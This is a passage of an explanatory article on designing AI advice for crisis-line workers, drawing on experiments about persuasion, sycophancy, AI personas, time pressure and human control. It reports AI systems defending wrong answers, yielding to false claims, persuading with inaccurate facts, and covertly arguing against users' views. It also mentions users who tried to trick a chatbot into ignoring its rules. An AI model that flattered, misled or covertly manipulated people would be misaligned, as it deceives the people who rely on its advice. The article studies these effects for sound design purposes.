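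Downes (2026), a writer on education technology, also objects that the model dates from 2023, that the business problem may not have a single correct answer, and that a language model told to "validate" its answer will naturally defend it, as a person would. If so, someone who wants evidence against the AI's answer may do better to ask "What in this call suggests he is not violent?" than "Can you justify this?", though the study did not compare the two kinds of question.

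In the larger group of 244, about 60% worked in constant back-and-forth with GPT-4, and Fortune (2026) describes them pushing back on its answers and exposing contradictions. Another 14% asked it narrow questions and kept control of the overall problem, and 27% handed over nearly all the work. The 14% made the most accurate recommendations. They chose to work this way, so they may simply have been better at the task, but the result doesn't support the idea that debating an AI is the best way to check it.

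### How persuasive an arguing AI can be

Experiments on persuasion suggest that a worker who is right may still lose an argument with an AI. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. The models became up to 51% more persuasive with extra training for persuasion, and up to 27% more persuasive with different instructions.

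The Decoder reports that the researchers tried eight strategies, including storytelling and asking about people's views before making a case, and that simply telling the AI to give as many facts and as much evidence as possible worked best. Each extra factual claim moved opinion by about 0.3 percentage points, though not all of the claims were true. GPT-4 began its defence against the consultants in much the same way. A long reply full of figures can therefore change a worker's mind even if the figures are wrong or irrelevant.

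In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI out-persuaded championship debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Moody, in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, cautions that participants gave the conversations an average of 14 minutes of sincere attention, which may be far more than most people give an opposing view in daily life. A crisis-line worker has less time but knows more about the subject than most people know about a charity or a tax policy. We can't infer from this finding how often an AI would persuade a crisis-line worker, but a designer should not assume that a skilled worker can out-argue it.

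People may also be less defensive with an AI than with a colleague. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes research by Tormala and Lu, which found that people were more open to opposing messages when they thought an AI had written them. They considered an AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. An AI that argues politely could avoid much of the reactance that an order provokes, while pressing just as hard.

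People's trust in an AI doesn't protect them from being misled by it. In the experiments in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, people's trust in the AI rose whether it argued for or against a conspiracy theory, but it rose more when the AI argued for one.

### An AI that gives way

Language models also have the opposite fault, sycophancy, which is a tendency to flatter users and agree with them at the expense of the truth. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, tested how 224 people reacted to it. Each participant discussed driverless cars with a chatbot, which began with an overview of the benefits and risks and then asked for their opinion. An adaptive version then supported whatever view they gave, while a consistent version kept presenting both sides. The chatbot's tone was also either complimentary or neutral.

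The adaptive chatbot provoked less reactance than the consistent one, with averages of 2.09 and 2.75 respectively. The questions used a scale from 1 to 7, so neither chatbot annoyed people much. The consistent chatbot presented both sides without arguing, but it still irritated people slightly more. An AI that pressed one side might have produced a larger difference.

The effect on trust depended on whether the chatbot also paid compliments. Participants rated how authentic it seemed, and higher scores meant its messages felt less artificial and insincere.

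| | Took the user's side | Kept presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

People who found the chatbot more authentic also tended to trust it more. Through its effect on perceived authenticity, agreement lowered trust when it came with praise and raised trust when the tone was neutral. Agreement also reduced reactance, which led people to rate the chatbot as more reliable and expert and made them more willing to use it again. These are estimates of agreement's effects through authenticity and reactance, not differences in average trust between the groups. The study was also a weak test of compliments, because people rated the complimentary chatbot only slightly higher for warmth and praise than the neutral one (4.97 versus 4.81).

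Sun and Wang's results suggest that when an AI gives way to a person, it is most dangerous if the person doesn't notice. A worker may become suspicious if the AI answers, "You're absolutely right, what a thoughtful decision!" But if the AI says "Medical help is appropriate here" only because the worker has already chosen medics, the worker may take that as a considered second opinion. The experiment could not measure how many mistakes this would cause, because opinions about driverless cars have no correct answer.

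Models vary greatly in how readily they give way on questions of fact. Digital Trends' *AI chatbots will agree and misinform* describes a University of Arizona experiment in which researchers presented seven older models with 100 false statements and repeated them up to 50 times. GPT-3.5 affirmed false statements in 12.3% of interactions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 0.08%. GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of the statements at first but agreed with 18 after 50 repetitions. Most models also resisted hostile argument, but DeepSeek-R1's rate of affirming false statements rose from 1% to 22.2%. The models were more likely to give way on obscure subjects, which suggests they may also give way on a crisis line, where nothing on the internet can settle what a caller meant.

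A model can also apologise without changing its answer. In TechRadar's *I tried lying to ChatGPT and Gemini, claiming to be an expert*, a journalist informally tested ChatGPT by making false claims about climate change, inventing credentials and threatening to delete the account. ChatGPT apologised for being too defensive and said the journalist's argument had merit, but its answers stayed in line with the scientific consensus. ChatGPT was right not to change its answers, but a busy worker could read the apology as a concession. GPT-4's apologies to the consultants could be misread in the same way. When someone contradicts an AI, it should therefore begin its reply by stating whether its recommendation has changed.

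### Correcting an expert in front of a client

In medicine, law or finance, a client may be present when an AI contradicts the expert, whereas on a crisis line only the worker sees the AI's objection. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 157 people who played students planning courses with a human counsellor. In some versions the counsellor missed an invalid course choice and then, depending on the version, corrected it unaided, asked an AI to check the plan, or received an automatic warning from an AI. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule.

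After seeing the counsellor make a mistake, people trusted the counsellor less and were less willing to use the same one again, even though the mistake was corrected. They did not trust the AI more for correcting mistakes. The loss of trust in the counsellor looked smallest when the AI stepped in automatically and largest when no AI was involved, but these differences were not statistically significant. With about 26 people in each of its six versions, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

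An expert who expects public corrections to damage a client's trust has a reason to resent them or to turn the AI off. Private corrections would avoid this, because the client would see only the correct plan, as in the versions without a mistake. But clients might want to know if their counsellor often needs correcting. A sensible compromise is for the AI to warn the expert privately first, and for the organisation to keep a record of the errors. If a mistake could cause harm before the expert reads a private message, the AI should give the warning publicly.

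### A coach that people could ignore

An experiment with an AI coach gives some support for showing advice and then stopping. In *I followed what felt right, not what I was told*, Taheri, El Alaoui and colleagues (2026) asked 160 people to judge 40 short scenes, half of which showed subtle prejudice against disabled people. Three groups then chatted with a disabled character played by a language model, while a fourth read about the subject instead. In two of the chat groups, the coach privately suggested either prejudiced or inclusive replies and did not argue if people ignored it. The third chat group had no coach.

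People often rejected the prejudiced suggestions and used the inclusive ones to help structure the conversation. The prejudiced coach made people better at telling prejudiced scenes from neutral ones, perhaps because they had to work out what was wrong with its suggestions. But it also made their judgements more negative overall.

This is what a designer would want from advice that people are free to ignore, but the bad suggestions were probably easy to recognise. A wrong reading of an ambiguous call is harder to recognise. The experiment also had no coach that argued back, so it cannot show that stopping works better than arguing.

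### A procedure for handling disagreement

No published experiment seems to have tested a complete procedure for disagreements between an AI advisor and a professional. The procedure below suits a crisis line, and evidence supports some of its steps.

1. **The worker chooses and notes a reason before seeing the AI's recommendation.** The face-matching experiments by Kokje and colleagues tested an early judgement, though not the written reason. People then used most of the AI's correct objections, but shared its mistakes about as often as before.

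2. **The AI replies once.** It gives the recommendation, the caller's words that support it, and how often it has been right when workers rejected its advice. It leaves out praise, apologies and extra statistics. Nobody has compared a single reply with continued argument. Designers should also instruct the AI to use only accurate arguments, which reduced the number of false beliefs it created in the conspiracy experiments.

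3. **The AI changes its recommendation only if the worker supplies a new fact or identifies an error, and it names the reason for the change.** "Changed to medics: the knife is in another room" gives the worker something to check. Sun and Wang recommend showing users when an AI adapts to their views, but they did not test this.

4. **The worker checks the disputed fact outside the conversation.** They can replay the call, look up the address, or ask a colleague who has not seen the AI's answer. The BCG researchers recommend outside checks, and also suggest training staff to recognise persuasive tactics and using separate AI systems as critics. Their study tested none of these measures. An AI critic adds little if it shares the advisor's blind spots.

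5. **The worker decides, and the AI does not return to the subject unless something new happens on the call.** The worker records why they disagreed, as Okoone also advises, and the organisation later compares these reasons with the outcomes.

Asking the AI to reconsider may not be an adequate substitute for the fourth step. In the Arizona experiment, four of the seven models corrected all their earlier errors when the researchers gave them a fresh chance, but those errors were mostly plain falsehoods that the models had first rejected and then accepted under pressure. When the consultants asked GPT-4 about its own mistaken analysis, it defended that analysis. If workers do ask an AI to reconsider, they should start a new conversation and leave out both its earlier answer and their own.

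If a mistaken conversation has changed someone's mind, a corrective one can help. In the conspiracy experiments, people who later talked to an AI that corrected the false claims ended up believing them less than they had at the start. Such a correction would be useful in training, when there is time to review a case, but it would come too late for a caller whose house the police have already entered.

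Asking a colleague for an opinion takes staff time, so an organisation needs to know when it is worthwhile. In the example with the weaker AI, 22 disagreements remain after the first advice, and the worker is right in 12 of them. If a colleague settled all 22 and got 70% right, the team's score would rise from 82 to about 85. A colleague who is right in more than 55% of these cases would do better than the worker. With the stronger AI, the same colleague would raise the score from about 86 to 93, but following the AI in every remaining disagreement would raise it to 95. These cases are probably harder than average, so 70% may be optimistic. An organisation can measure its colleagues' accuracy by giving them a sample of past disagreements without showing them what the worker or the AI decided.

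## How to allow for stress, time pressure and experience

Replaying a call or asking a colleague takes time, and a crisis-line worker with a long queue may have none to spare. The way an AI gives advice can make the work more stressful, and a worker who is already under stress may use the same advice differently. Rewriting the AI's messages can remove stress that the AI causes, but not stress caused by a long queue.

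### A supportive and a hostile AI supervisor

A 2026 experiment by Aleksandra Przegalińska, Tamilla Triantoro and colleagues tested whether an AI's manner can cause stress by itself. Participants did a simulated marketing task with a chatbot introduced as their supervisor. One version followed "servant leadership", a management style in which leaders see their job as supporting staff. The other drew on the "dark triad", psychologists' name for narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. This version was sarcastic and impatient, took credit for work and blamed the user. Kozminski University's *Does your AI have a personality problem?* notes that the two versions differed in style, not competence.

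Quinnipiac University's *Professor explores the hidden psychological effects of AI personas in research study* (2026) reports that people with a hostile chatbot showed significantly more stress and arousal. The researchers used electrodes to record sweating and small movements of the muscles used to frown and smile. Recording the face helps because people also sweat when they are pleasantly excited, while frowning suggests that the feeling is unpleasant.

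People also argued more with the hostile chatbot, tried to get around its restrictions, and had longer and less productive conversations with it. Infobae's *¿Tu IA tiene un problema de personalidad?* (2026), a Spanish edition of the researchers' article in Harvard Business Review, adds that only people in the hostile group immediately tried to trick the chatbot into ignoring its rules or playing another character. Independent experts judged the supportive group's work more complete, more original and a better fit with the strategy.

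Neither university gives the number of participants or the size of these differences, so it is hard to say how much harm a hostile manner does. The experiment also had no neutral chatbot, so the hostile version may have made people's work worse, the supportive version may have made it better, or both. Stress may not explain the difference in quality, since people who spend a session arguing have less attention left for marketing.

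Hostility is also different from force. "You must send the police" is forceful without insulting anyone, while a hostile message such as "You missed the knife again, as usual" may not press for any action. The experiment is a good reason to keep blame and sarcasm out of an advisor's messages, but it doesn't show that firm, civil advice from an AI is stressful.

### What satisfaction surveys miss

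The two groups' answers to standard satisfaction surveys after the task differed only slightly. Quinnipiac University reports that people's descriptions of their own feelings also did not fully reflect the stress the sensors recorded. An employer who relied on the surveys would have concluded that the two chatbots were about equally good.

People may still have answered the survey questions accurately. Each person used only one of the chatbots and had nothing to compare it with. The hostile one was just as competent, so its users could honestly say they were satisfied with the tool. Triantoro warns that people may say a tool is fine "while their behavior and output say otherwise". Questions about how often the AI had blamed participants, or how tense they felt during the task, might have revealed a larger difference.

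The researchers also advise employers to measure friction, the extra effort people spend on dealing with the system. Its signs are long exchanges, repeated rewording of the same request, and attempts to argue with the AI or override it. Infobae notes that all of these appear in ordinary usage logs, so employers don't need sensors. People may use a high-friction tool heavily because they have no choice. If every crisis-line worker has to open the AI on every call, the number of logins doesn't show how well it works.

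Sorting workers' overrides by whether the AI was right is more useful to an employer than simply minimizing friction. An AI that agreed with every worker would cause almost no friction, but Kozminski University reports the researchers' warning that an overly agreeable AI can be just as harmful. Workers also ought to override an AI when it is wrong. If they start rejecting more correct advice after a change of wording, the new wording is a likely cause. If they mostly reject wrong advice, the employer should improve the AI's accuracy before adjusting its tone.

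The researchers also recommend treating attempts to bypass an AI as a sign of bad design before treating them as misconduct. This seems sensible when staff have no hostile intent, and fixing the design may cost less than policing them.

### Believing that a teammate is an AI

An AI teammate may be stressful even if it is polite and competent. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, the experiment in which mixed teams talked less, teams of three steered a spacecraft through rings in virtual reality, with each member controlling one kind of movement. Ten teams were all human. In the other twelve, the third pilot was an experimenter who knew the task well, but whom the researchers described as an advanced AI called "Alice".

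People who flew with Alice had wider pupils as they approached and passed the rings, which is a sign of arousal. They also moved the controls more often than people in all-human teams, although Alice moved them about as often as a human in the same role. The researchers suggest that people were trying to compensate for faults they imagined in the AI. Teams with Alice passed fewer rings overall, and the difference was significant on the intermediate and hard courses but not on the easy one.

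The all-human teams did better even in trials where nobody was allowed to speak, so the loss of conversation can't explain the whole gap. The gap also didn't close as people got used to Alice. It was not significant in the first session but was clear in the second and third, even though people came to rate Alice as more helpful and trustworthy. As in the marketing experiment, people's opinions of the AI were a poor guide to how well they worked with it.

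Believing that Alice was an AI may not be the only cause of the difference. Alice was an expert trained to behave consistently, while the third pilot in the all-human teams was a beginner learning the task with the others. The researchers also ran the two kinds of team in separate phases. A cleaner test would use the same expert every time and tell only half of the teams that their teammate was an AI. People's arousal may also have been a result of their team's struggles rather than the cause, because pupils widen with mental effort.

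### Relying on an AI that one distrusts

Distrust is most useful to people who can check the AI's work. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals at a large technology company work with an AI agent on a task from a data-science job assessment. They had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data did not record who had left, so they had to create a substitute measure of leaving. The agent tended to build this measure from the same information it then used to make predictions, which produced high but meaningless accuracy. Two of the experts and none of the novices noticed this circularity in their own models.

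One designer with little data-science experience was less comfortable delegating to AI than anyone else in the study. The designer completed 63% of the task, more than the typical participant, but reported a mental load of 4 out of 5 and gave the lowest possible ratings for success, confidence and understanding. "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it. But I need to," the designer said while working. Ma and colleagues conclude only that people in this position may suffer distress. Five of the 20 participants were novices with low trust in AI, but the evidence of distress comes mainly from this designer.

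Among all 20 participants, those who trusted AI more before the session were more confident in their results afterwards (correlation 0.68) and more satisfied with the AI (0.53), but their work was no more complete or valid. They tended to report less mental load, though this correlation was weaker (−0.39) and not statistically significant. People with more data-science experience tended to trust AI more, so experience may account for some of the extra confidence.

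A manager who encourages nervous staff to trust the AI could make them feel better, but nothing in these results suggests that their work would improve. It would be safer to give a distrustful newcomer on the crisis line a reason for the AI's advice that they can check against the call, or a colleague who can take the case. Without either, the newcomer has to act on a judgement they don't believe in and will be held responsible for.

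### Money at stake and a 30-second limit

Outside pressure can also change how well people use advice, even if the AI's manner stays the same. In *Raising the Stakes*, Haduong and Smith (2024) tested this with online workers who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, both before and after seeing the AI's answer.

The first version of the paper reported that pressure improved decisions. It analysed 85 people. Those who expected to lose $0.80 of a $2 bonus for each mistake switched to correct advice more often than people on fixed pay, and resisted wrong advice about as well. Those who expected to lose only $0.10 for each mistake resisted wrong advice less well than people on fixed pay.

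These effects were very small, at about 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the money made no significant difference to accuracy. People were right only 48% of the time on fixed pay and 49% with a bonus at risk, which is no better than guessing. The researchers had also chosen the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. People who could not judge the reviews themselves therefore had little chance to use the AI's advice well under any kind of pressure.

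The revised version covers 302 people and adds a 30-second time limit. It also compares giving people the AI's answer alone, with the influential words highlighted, and with a reason written by a language model. The table shows how pressure changed people's use of the advice.

| Help | Money at risk | 30-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | Little change with right advice, accepted more wrong advice | Little change with right advice, accepted more wrong advice |
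| Highlighted words | Accepted more right advice, no change with wrong advice | Accepted less right advice and more wrong advice |
| Written reason | Accepted less right advice and more wrong advice | Accepted less right advice and more wrong advice |

Having money at risk made people spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer on the advice, but hardly changed their accuracy. The time limit lowered accuracy overall. One participant described giving up on the timed reviews and going with whatever the AI had decided. Following the AI cannot fully explain the drop, because people who did so would have accepted more right advice as well as more wrong advice. The time limit also seems to have made people worse at telling right advice from wrong.

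Participants usually had time left when they answered. Haduong and Smith compare their behaviour to choking, in which anxiety makes people perform badly when it matters most. If feeling rushed causes some of the poor performance, a crisis line could reduce that feeling by removing countdown clocks and flashing reminders from the screen, even if it cannot give workers more time. Haduong and Smith also cite research by Swaroop and colleagues, who gave people a medical task about aliens and found that slowing down those who over-relied on the AI could improve their performance under time pressure. Forcing workers to pause makes sense only where a delay of a few seconds does no harm.

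Responsibility is another kind of pressure. Haduong and Smith describe a survey by Gazit and colleagues in which the pressure of responsibility led managers to rely on AI less appropriately. The researchers asked managers what they would do and did not observe them at work. Still, the survey casts doubt on the idea that people will use advice carefully just because they are accountable for the result.

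Two later studies put professionals under time pressure, but neither compared hurried with unhurried work. The emergency providers in Mastrianni and colleagues' experiment had about two minutes per case, yet they rarely changed a right answer to follow wrong advice. They knew the work, unlike the people judging hotel reviews, who were mostly guessing. Expertise may therefore protect people from some effects of time pressure, as Haduong and Smith expected.

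In the data-science study, the 30-minute limit seems to have forced people to choose between finishing and understanding. Those who understood their models well completed 30% of the task on average, compared with 76% for the others. Experts were less likely than novices to finish a working model. Ma and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that AI narrows the gap between skilled and unskilled people when time is short, but helps skilled people more when time is unlimited. An employer who tests an AI only in short sessions may therefore underestimate how much experienced staff could gain from it.

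### Matching the tone to experience

If experienced people use advice differently, an AI could adapt how it speaks to them. In a study of 52 clinicians who diagnosed breast images, Francisco Maria Calisto and colleagues (2023) compared a conventional AI with one that adapted its tone and explanations to the clinician's experience. FMCalisto's *Personalized AI for Medical Diagnosis*, the lead researcher's own summary, reports that the adaptive AI led to faster and more accurate diagnoses, especially among novices, and that clinicians trusted it more.

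People often cite this study for a 39.2% drop in errors among interns and junior clinicians with an assertive AI, and a 5.5% drop among middle and senior clinicians with a suggestive one. These figures appear in a blog post by Simbo AI, which sells AI to medical practices. Simbo AI also reports that both groups worked nearly 1.4 times as fast. Calisto's summary supports the direction of these results but gives no percentages, so a buyer should not rely on the exact numbers.

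Even if the percentages are correct, they don't show that each group got the tone that suited it best, because they only compare each group's adapted AI with the conventional one. A fair test of matching would also have juniors use the suggestive AI and seniors use the assertive one. Seniors may also have had fewer errors to correct. If juniors made 20 errors in 100 cases, a 39.2% drop would leave about 12. If seniors made 10, a 5.5% drop would leave between 9 and 10. The AI also adapted its explanations, so better explanations could have produced some of the benefit.

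Firm advice might suit juniors simply because they make more mistakes, so an AI that disagrees with a junior is more likely to be right than one that disagrees with a senior. This reason doesn't depend on how juniors respond to tone. Suppose an AI is right in 90% of two-option cases, a junior in 70% and a senior in 92%, and that their mistakes are independent.

| In 1,000 cases | Junior | Senior |
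|---|---|---|
| They disagree and the AI is right | 270 | 72 |
| They disagree and the person is right | 70 | 92 |
| Share of disagreements in which the AI is right | 79% | 44% |

The junior should usually defer to this AI, and the senior should defer slightly less than half the time, so an assertive tone would suit juniors and a suggestive one would suit seniors. But how often someone should defer depends on their accuracy, not their job title or years of service. A senior clinician reading an unfamiliar kind of scan may be no more accurate than the junior. An organisation that records disagreements with the AI can use those records to set the tone.

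An assertive tone is also riskier for juniors in one respect, because they are less able to spot when the AI is wrong. In the example, a junior who always deferred to the AI would gain 270 correct answers and lose 70, but this could still do more harm than good if the 70 include most of the dangerous mistakes. The junior would also get little practice in disagreeing with an AI, which they will need to do as a senior.

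Later research on matching has mostly concerned personality, and its results are mixed. MIT Sloan's *What personality pairings most improve human–AI collaboration?* describes Sinan Aral's advertising research, in which some pairings improved the work, such as extraverted people with an extraverted AI. Matching by personality made no reliable difference in Rahman and colleagues' stock-picking experiment. Neither study repeats Calisto's comparison of junior and senior clinicians. Morrison and colleagues' bird experiment is closer because it compared experts with novices, who wanted much the same tone. Until someone repeats the breast-imaging experiment with both tones for both groups, a cautious designer would use the same wording for everyone and give juniors more evidence to check.

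### When stress and advice feed each other

An AI advisor that adds to stress could make people worse at using its advice. Suppose a crisis line's AI repeats its warnings more often when the queue is long. The repeated warnings make workers feel more rushed, and rushed workers reject more good advice and accept more bad advice. If their mistakes trigger more warnings, the AI will put the most pressure on the workers least able to judge whether it is right. The experiments on personas and time limits each tested one half of this loop, so its strength in practice is uncertain.

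An organisation can test the effects of the AI's manner and of time pressure together by replaying past calls in training. Workers would get either a plain message or a pressing one, and would work either at their own pace or against a time limit. If the pressing message raises stress even when workers set their own pace, the AI's manner is a cause. If workers judge advice less well under the time limit whichever message they get, time pressure is a cause, and rewording the message won't solve the problem. If the pressing message does harm only when time is short, a test without a time limit would miss that harm.

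A test of whether the time limit changes the effect of a message needs several times as many disagreements as a simple comparison of two messages. It should include new and experienced workers in every condition, or a difference in experience could look like an effect of stress. Until the results are in, a crisis line should at least make sure its AI does not become more insistent as the queue grows.

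## Whether the person still controls the decision

A crisis-line worker who accepts every recommendation because the queue is long still makes the final click on each call, so the log shows that a person decided, even though that person may not have controlled the decision. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out two conditions for control. They wrote mainly about weapons but meant the conditions to apply to other systems too, such as self-driving cars. They argue that being "in the loop" is not enough for control. Someone whose whole job is to press a button when a light comes on affects the outcome, but has neither the information nor the options to direct it.

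### Tracking and tracing

The first condition is tracking, which means that what the system does, including both its people and its machines, must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. On a crisis line, these reasons include the danger to the medical crew and to the caller.

Tracking depends on what would happen if the facts were different, so a good record does not prove it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

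The second condition is tracing. At least one person who designs or uses the system must understand what it can do, how it may affect the world, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Nobody meets this condition if the programmers know the system's limits but assume that its users will answer for the results, while the users accept responsibility but overestimate the system. Responsibility can also lie in an earlier choice, as when someone chooses to drink before driving and then crashes because they cannot control the car.

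Suppose the crisis line's AI was trained on old dispatch records, from a time when the police attended most calls from one district because it had few ambulances. The AI recommends sending the police for almost every call from there. A worker with a long queue takes a call from a frightened man in that district who has threatened nobody. The AI recommends the police, and the worker accepts the recommendation four seconds later.

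This decision does not track the relevant reasons. The AI would have recommended sending the police whether or not the man was armed, and a worker who accepts every recommendation would have sent them either way. Tracing also fails, because the worker believes the AI took into account what the man said. The developer knows about the old records but expects workers to catch bad recommendations, and the manager who bought the system looked only at its average accuracy.

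The manager could restore tracing by learning about the flaw and accepting responsibility for it, but the worker would still be clicking blindly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also allow a system to track the reasons of its designers or lawmakers instead of the operator's. A crisis line could therefore be under human control while the worker on the call has almost no control. An assessor should find out separately whether anyone controls the AI and whether the worker does.

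### The values inside a recommendation

A worker can lose control of a decision even if the AI reads every call accurately. Suppose it correctly estimates a 40% chance that a man will turn violent. Whether to send the police then depends on how bad each mistake would be. Counting only the harm from mistakes, the police are the better choice when

chance of violence > U / (U + V)

where U is the harm of sending police to a man who is not violent, and V is the harm of sending an unprotected crew to a man who is. If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50% and the man gets medics. If harm to the crew counts twice as much, the threshold falls to 33% and he gets the police. "Send the police" therefore depends on a judgement about how to weigh the crew against the caller, and the worker cannot see what that judgement was.

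Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, describes an attributability gap that arises when a decision tool relies on values that strongly influence the outcome and that the person has not endorsed. Zeiser's example is Susan, a recruiter who wants a gender balance and a good work ethic but is wary of workaholics. She uses an AI to rank applicants and cannot see exactly how it weighs experience against education or accounts for diversity. If she follows its ranking, she may deserve the blame for a bad hire, but the choice does not express her judgement. This is true even if the AI made no error, and even if its values happen to match hers, because she had no way of knowing that they did.

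Zeiser suggests letting people see and endorse the values in a tool, or adjust them. Adjustment works less well for a crisis line, because a caller's treatment would depend on who answered. The line could instead choose the weights, publish them, and explain them to staff. Switching from recommendations to flags would not entirely remove the problem. Zeiser argues that even descriptive advice can weaken a person's ownership of a decision, and someone must still choose how likely violence has to be before a flag appears.

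People can also act on advice without becoming better able to justify what they do. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, surveyed about 4,000 Americans and had some of them talk with an AI for up to five minutes about inflation and their finances. The AI generally recommended cutting back. The advice changed people's planned and actual spending but left their understanding of economic concepts largely the same. A worker who switches from medics to police after a similar exchange may struggle to explain the choice to the man's family.

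### Three ways to share triage with an AI

Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues tried to measure control in an experiment, described in *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming* (2025). They ran it in February 2021, when many people in the Netherlands feared that hospitals would run out of beds. Twenty-one people with no medical background played a physician in a simulated emergency unit. In each round they had to send 16 patients to intensive care, to an ordinary ward or home, with only three intensive-care beds and six ward beds. They had simplified versions of the official Dutch guidelines on how to do the most good for the whole group.

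Everyone first did a round alone. They then did three rounds with an AI, in random order:

- The AI gave statistics and advice, and the person decided.
- The person gave some of the patients to the AI, which handed back those it could not rank clearly.
- The AI decided about every patient, using the guidelines and values the person had stated beforehand.

The researchers measured three kinds of control. For subjective control, they asked people how much control they felt, and whether they were still content with four of their decisions when shown them again. For normative control, they counted how many decisions followed the guidelines, as judged by an ambulance nurse with over 20 years' experience. For moral control, they checked whether decisions matched the person's own views on whether age, gender, marital status and profession should affect a patient's priority.

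Only normative control, meaning how often teams followed the guidelines, differed significantly between rounds. Teams followed them in 54% of decisions overall. They did best when the person and the AI divided the patients, next best when the AI advised, and significantly worse when the AI decided for all the patients. Felt control and contentment did not differ significantly, though 21 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference. Scores on the moral measure were close to zero in every round, even when people worked alone, and the researchers concluded that a few direct questions had not captured people's real values.

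On this evidence, people kept more control when the AI advised them than when they delegated all triage to it. They could still decide about each patient, their decisions followed the guidelines more often, and more of the simulated patients survived. But the share of decisions that follow guidelines is an imperfect measure of control. It was lowest in the first round, when people made every decision themselves, so it must partly reflect how much the AI helped or how much practice people had. Van den Bosch and colleagues also believe that some participants deliberately broke a guideline for one patient to save a bed for a sicker one, which would show control but lower their score on this measure.

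People reported less moral load when the AI decided for them, meaning they felt less burdened by choices they would rather not make. A manager who wants to reduce strain might welcome this, but people may feel relieved because they are no longer the ones deciding. The researchers also cite an earlier study in which medical experts tended to distance themselves from an AI's decisions, even though they were told to stay critical. If the same happens at work, delegation could weaken tracing, because fewer people would feel accountable for the results.

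The experiment varied how people and the AI divided the work, but not how forcefully the AI gave advice. The AI that gave advice did not argue for it, and the researchers warned people that it could be wrong. The results therefore cannot show whether more forceful advice would have reduced people's control.

### From forceful advice to loss of control

The argument that forceful advice undermines control has three premises:

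1. Forceful advice makes people more likely to do what the AI recommends.
2. When people act because of that force, their decisions respond less to their own reasons.
3. A person controls a decision only if it responds to their own reasons.

Some evidence supports the first premise. In the crisis-line experiment by Adam and colleagues, people followed recommendations more than flags. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model changed people's political positions when it was instructed to argue for one side, but had no detectable effect when it only gave information. However, orders can provoke reactance, and assertive phrasing had no direct effect on reliance in the bird experiment.

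The second premise is less certain. "He just said he has a gun. Send the police now" is forceful, but a worker who missed the remark and wants to protect the crew would have a good reason of their own to change the decision. Without the warning, the gun would not have affected the decision. A correct, forceful warning can therefore improve tracking. "Send the police now" alone might lead to the same decision, but without giving the worker any fact to judge it by.

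Two experiments on conspiracy beliefs, with 2,193 participants in total, support this distinction. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested which features of an AI's arguments made people doubt a conspiracy theory they believed. The AI remained about as effective when the researchers told people beforehand that it would try to change their minds, or presented the conversation as a debate. It became much less effective only when they instructed it to persuade without facts or arguments. An AI that openly presses its view can therefore change minds mainly by giving people reasons. In these conversations, though, the evidence was mostly on the AI's side, and AI models can also persuade people with false claims.

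A person who is given reasons keeps control of the decision only if they can examine those reasons. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as bypassing that process through deception. A worker with ten seconds to decide cannot inspect a dozen claims, even if all of them are true. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI's advantage came from supplying more information faster. After coaching, expert humans could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

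People may also make less effort to object. In the experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), everyone talked to a language model, but some believed it was another person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they thought an AI could not be persuaded. Some forceful advice, such as GPT-4's escalating replies to the consultants who questioned it, can leave people without the time or motivation to test it, so the second premise is true of that advice.

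The third premise also needs qualifying, because people can exercise control in advance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss aircraft systems that steer a plane away from a collision. Pilots defer to these systems by default in a split-second emergency, though they can override them. A pilot then has little time to weigh reasons, but is supposed to check the system beforehand or rely on others to inspect it. The designers should make such checks possible.

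Similarly, workers on a crisis line could agree in advance that the AI should interrupt them with a command whenever a caller mentions a gun. They would keep control if they knew what triggered the command, had good evidence that it was reliable, and could override it, for example when the gun turned out to be a toy.

### Open and hidden persuasion

Gentle advice can threaten control more than an order does if people do not notice its influence. Someone who receives an order at least knows that the AI is directing them toward a particular outcome. The theory of responsibility that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on does not count a decision as under a person's control if it results from manipulation, subliminal persuasion or strong nudging, because the person has reason not to regard it as their own.

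The best evidence suggests that hidden persuasion changes people's views only slightly. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

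Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects equal 1 and 21 percentage points. The effect of an open conversation fades, but *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36% to 42% of it remained after a month. If the 21 points faded at that rate, 8 or 9 would remain, still far more than the 1 point from covert persuasion. This comparison is rough because the two experiments covered different issues.

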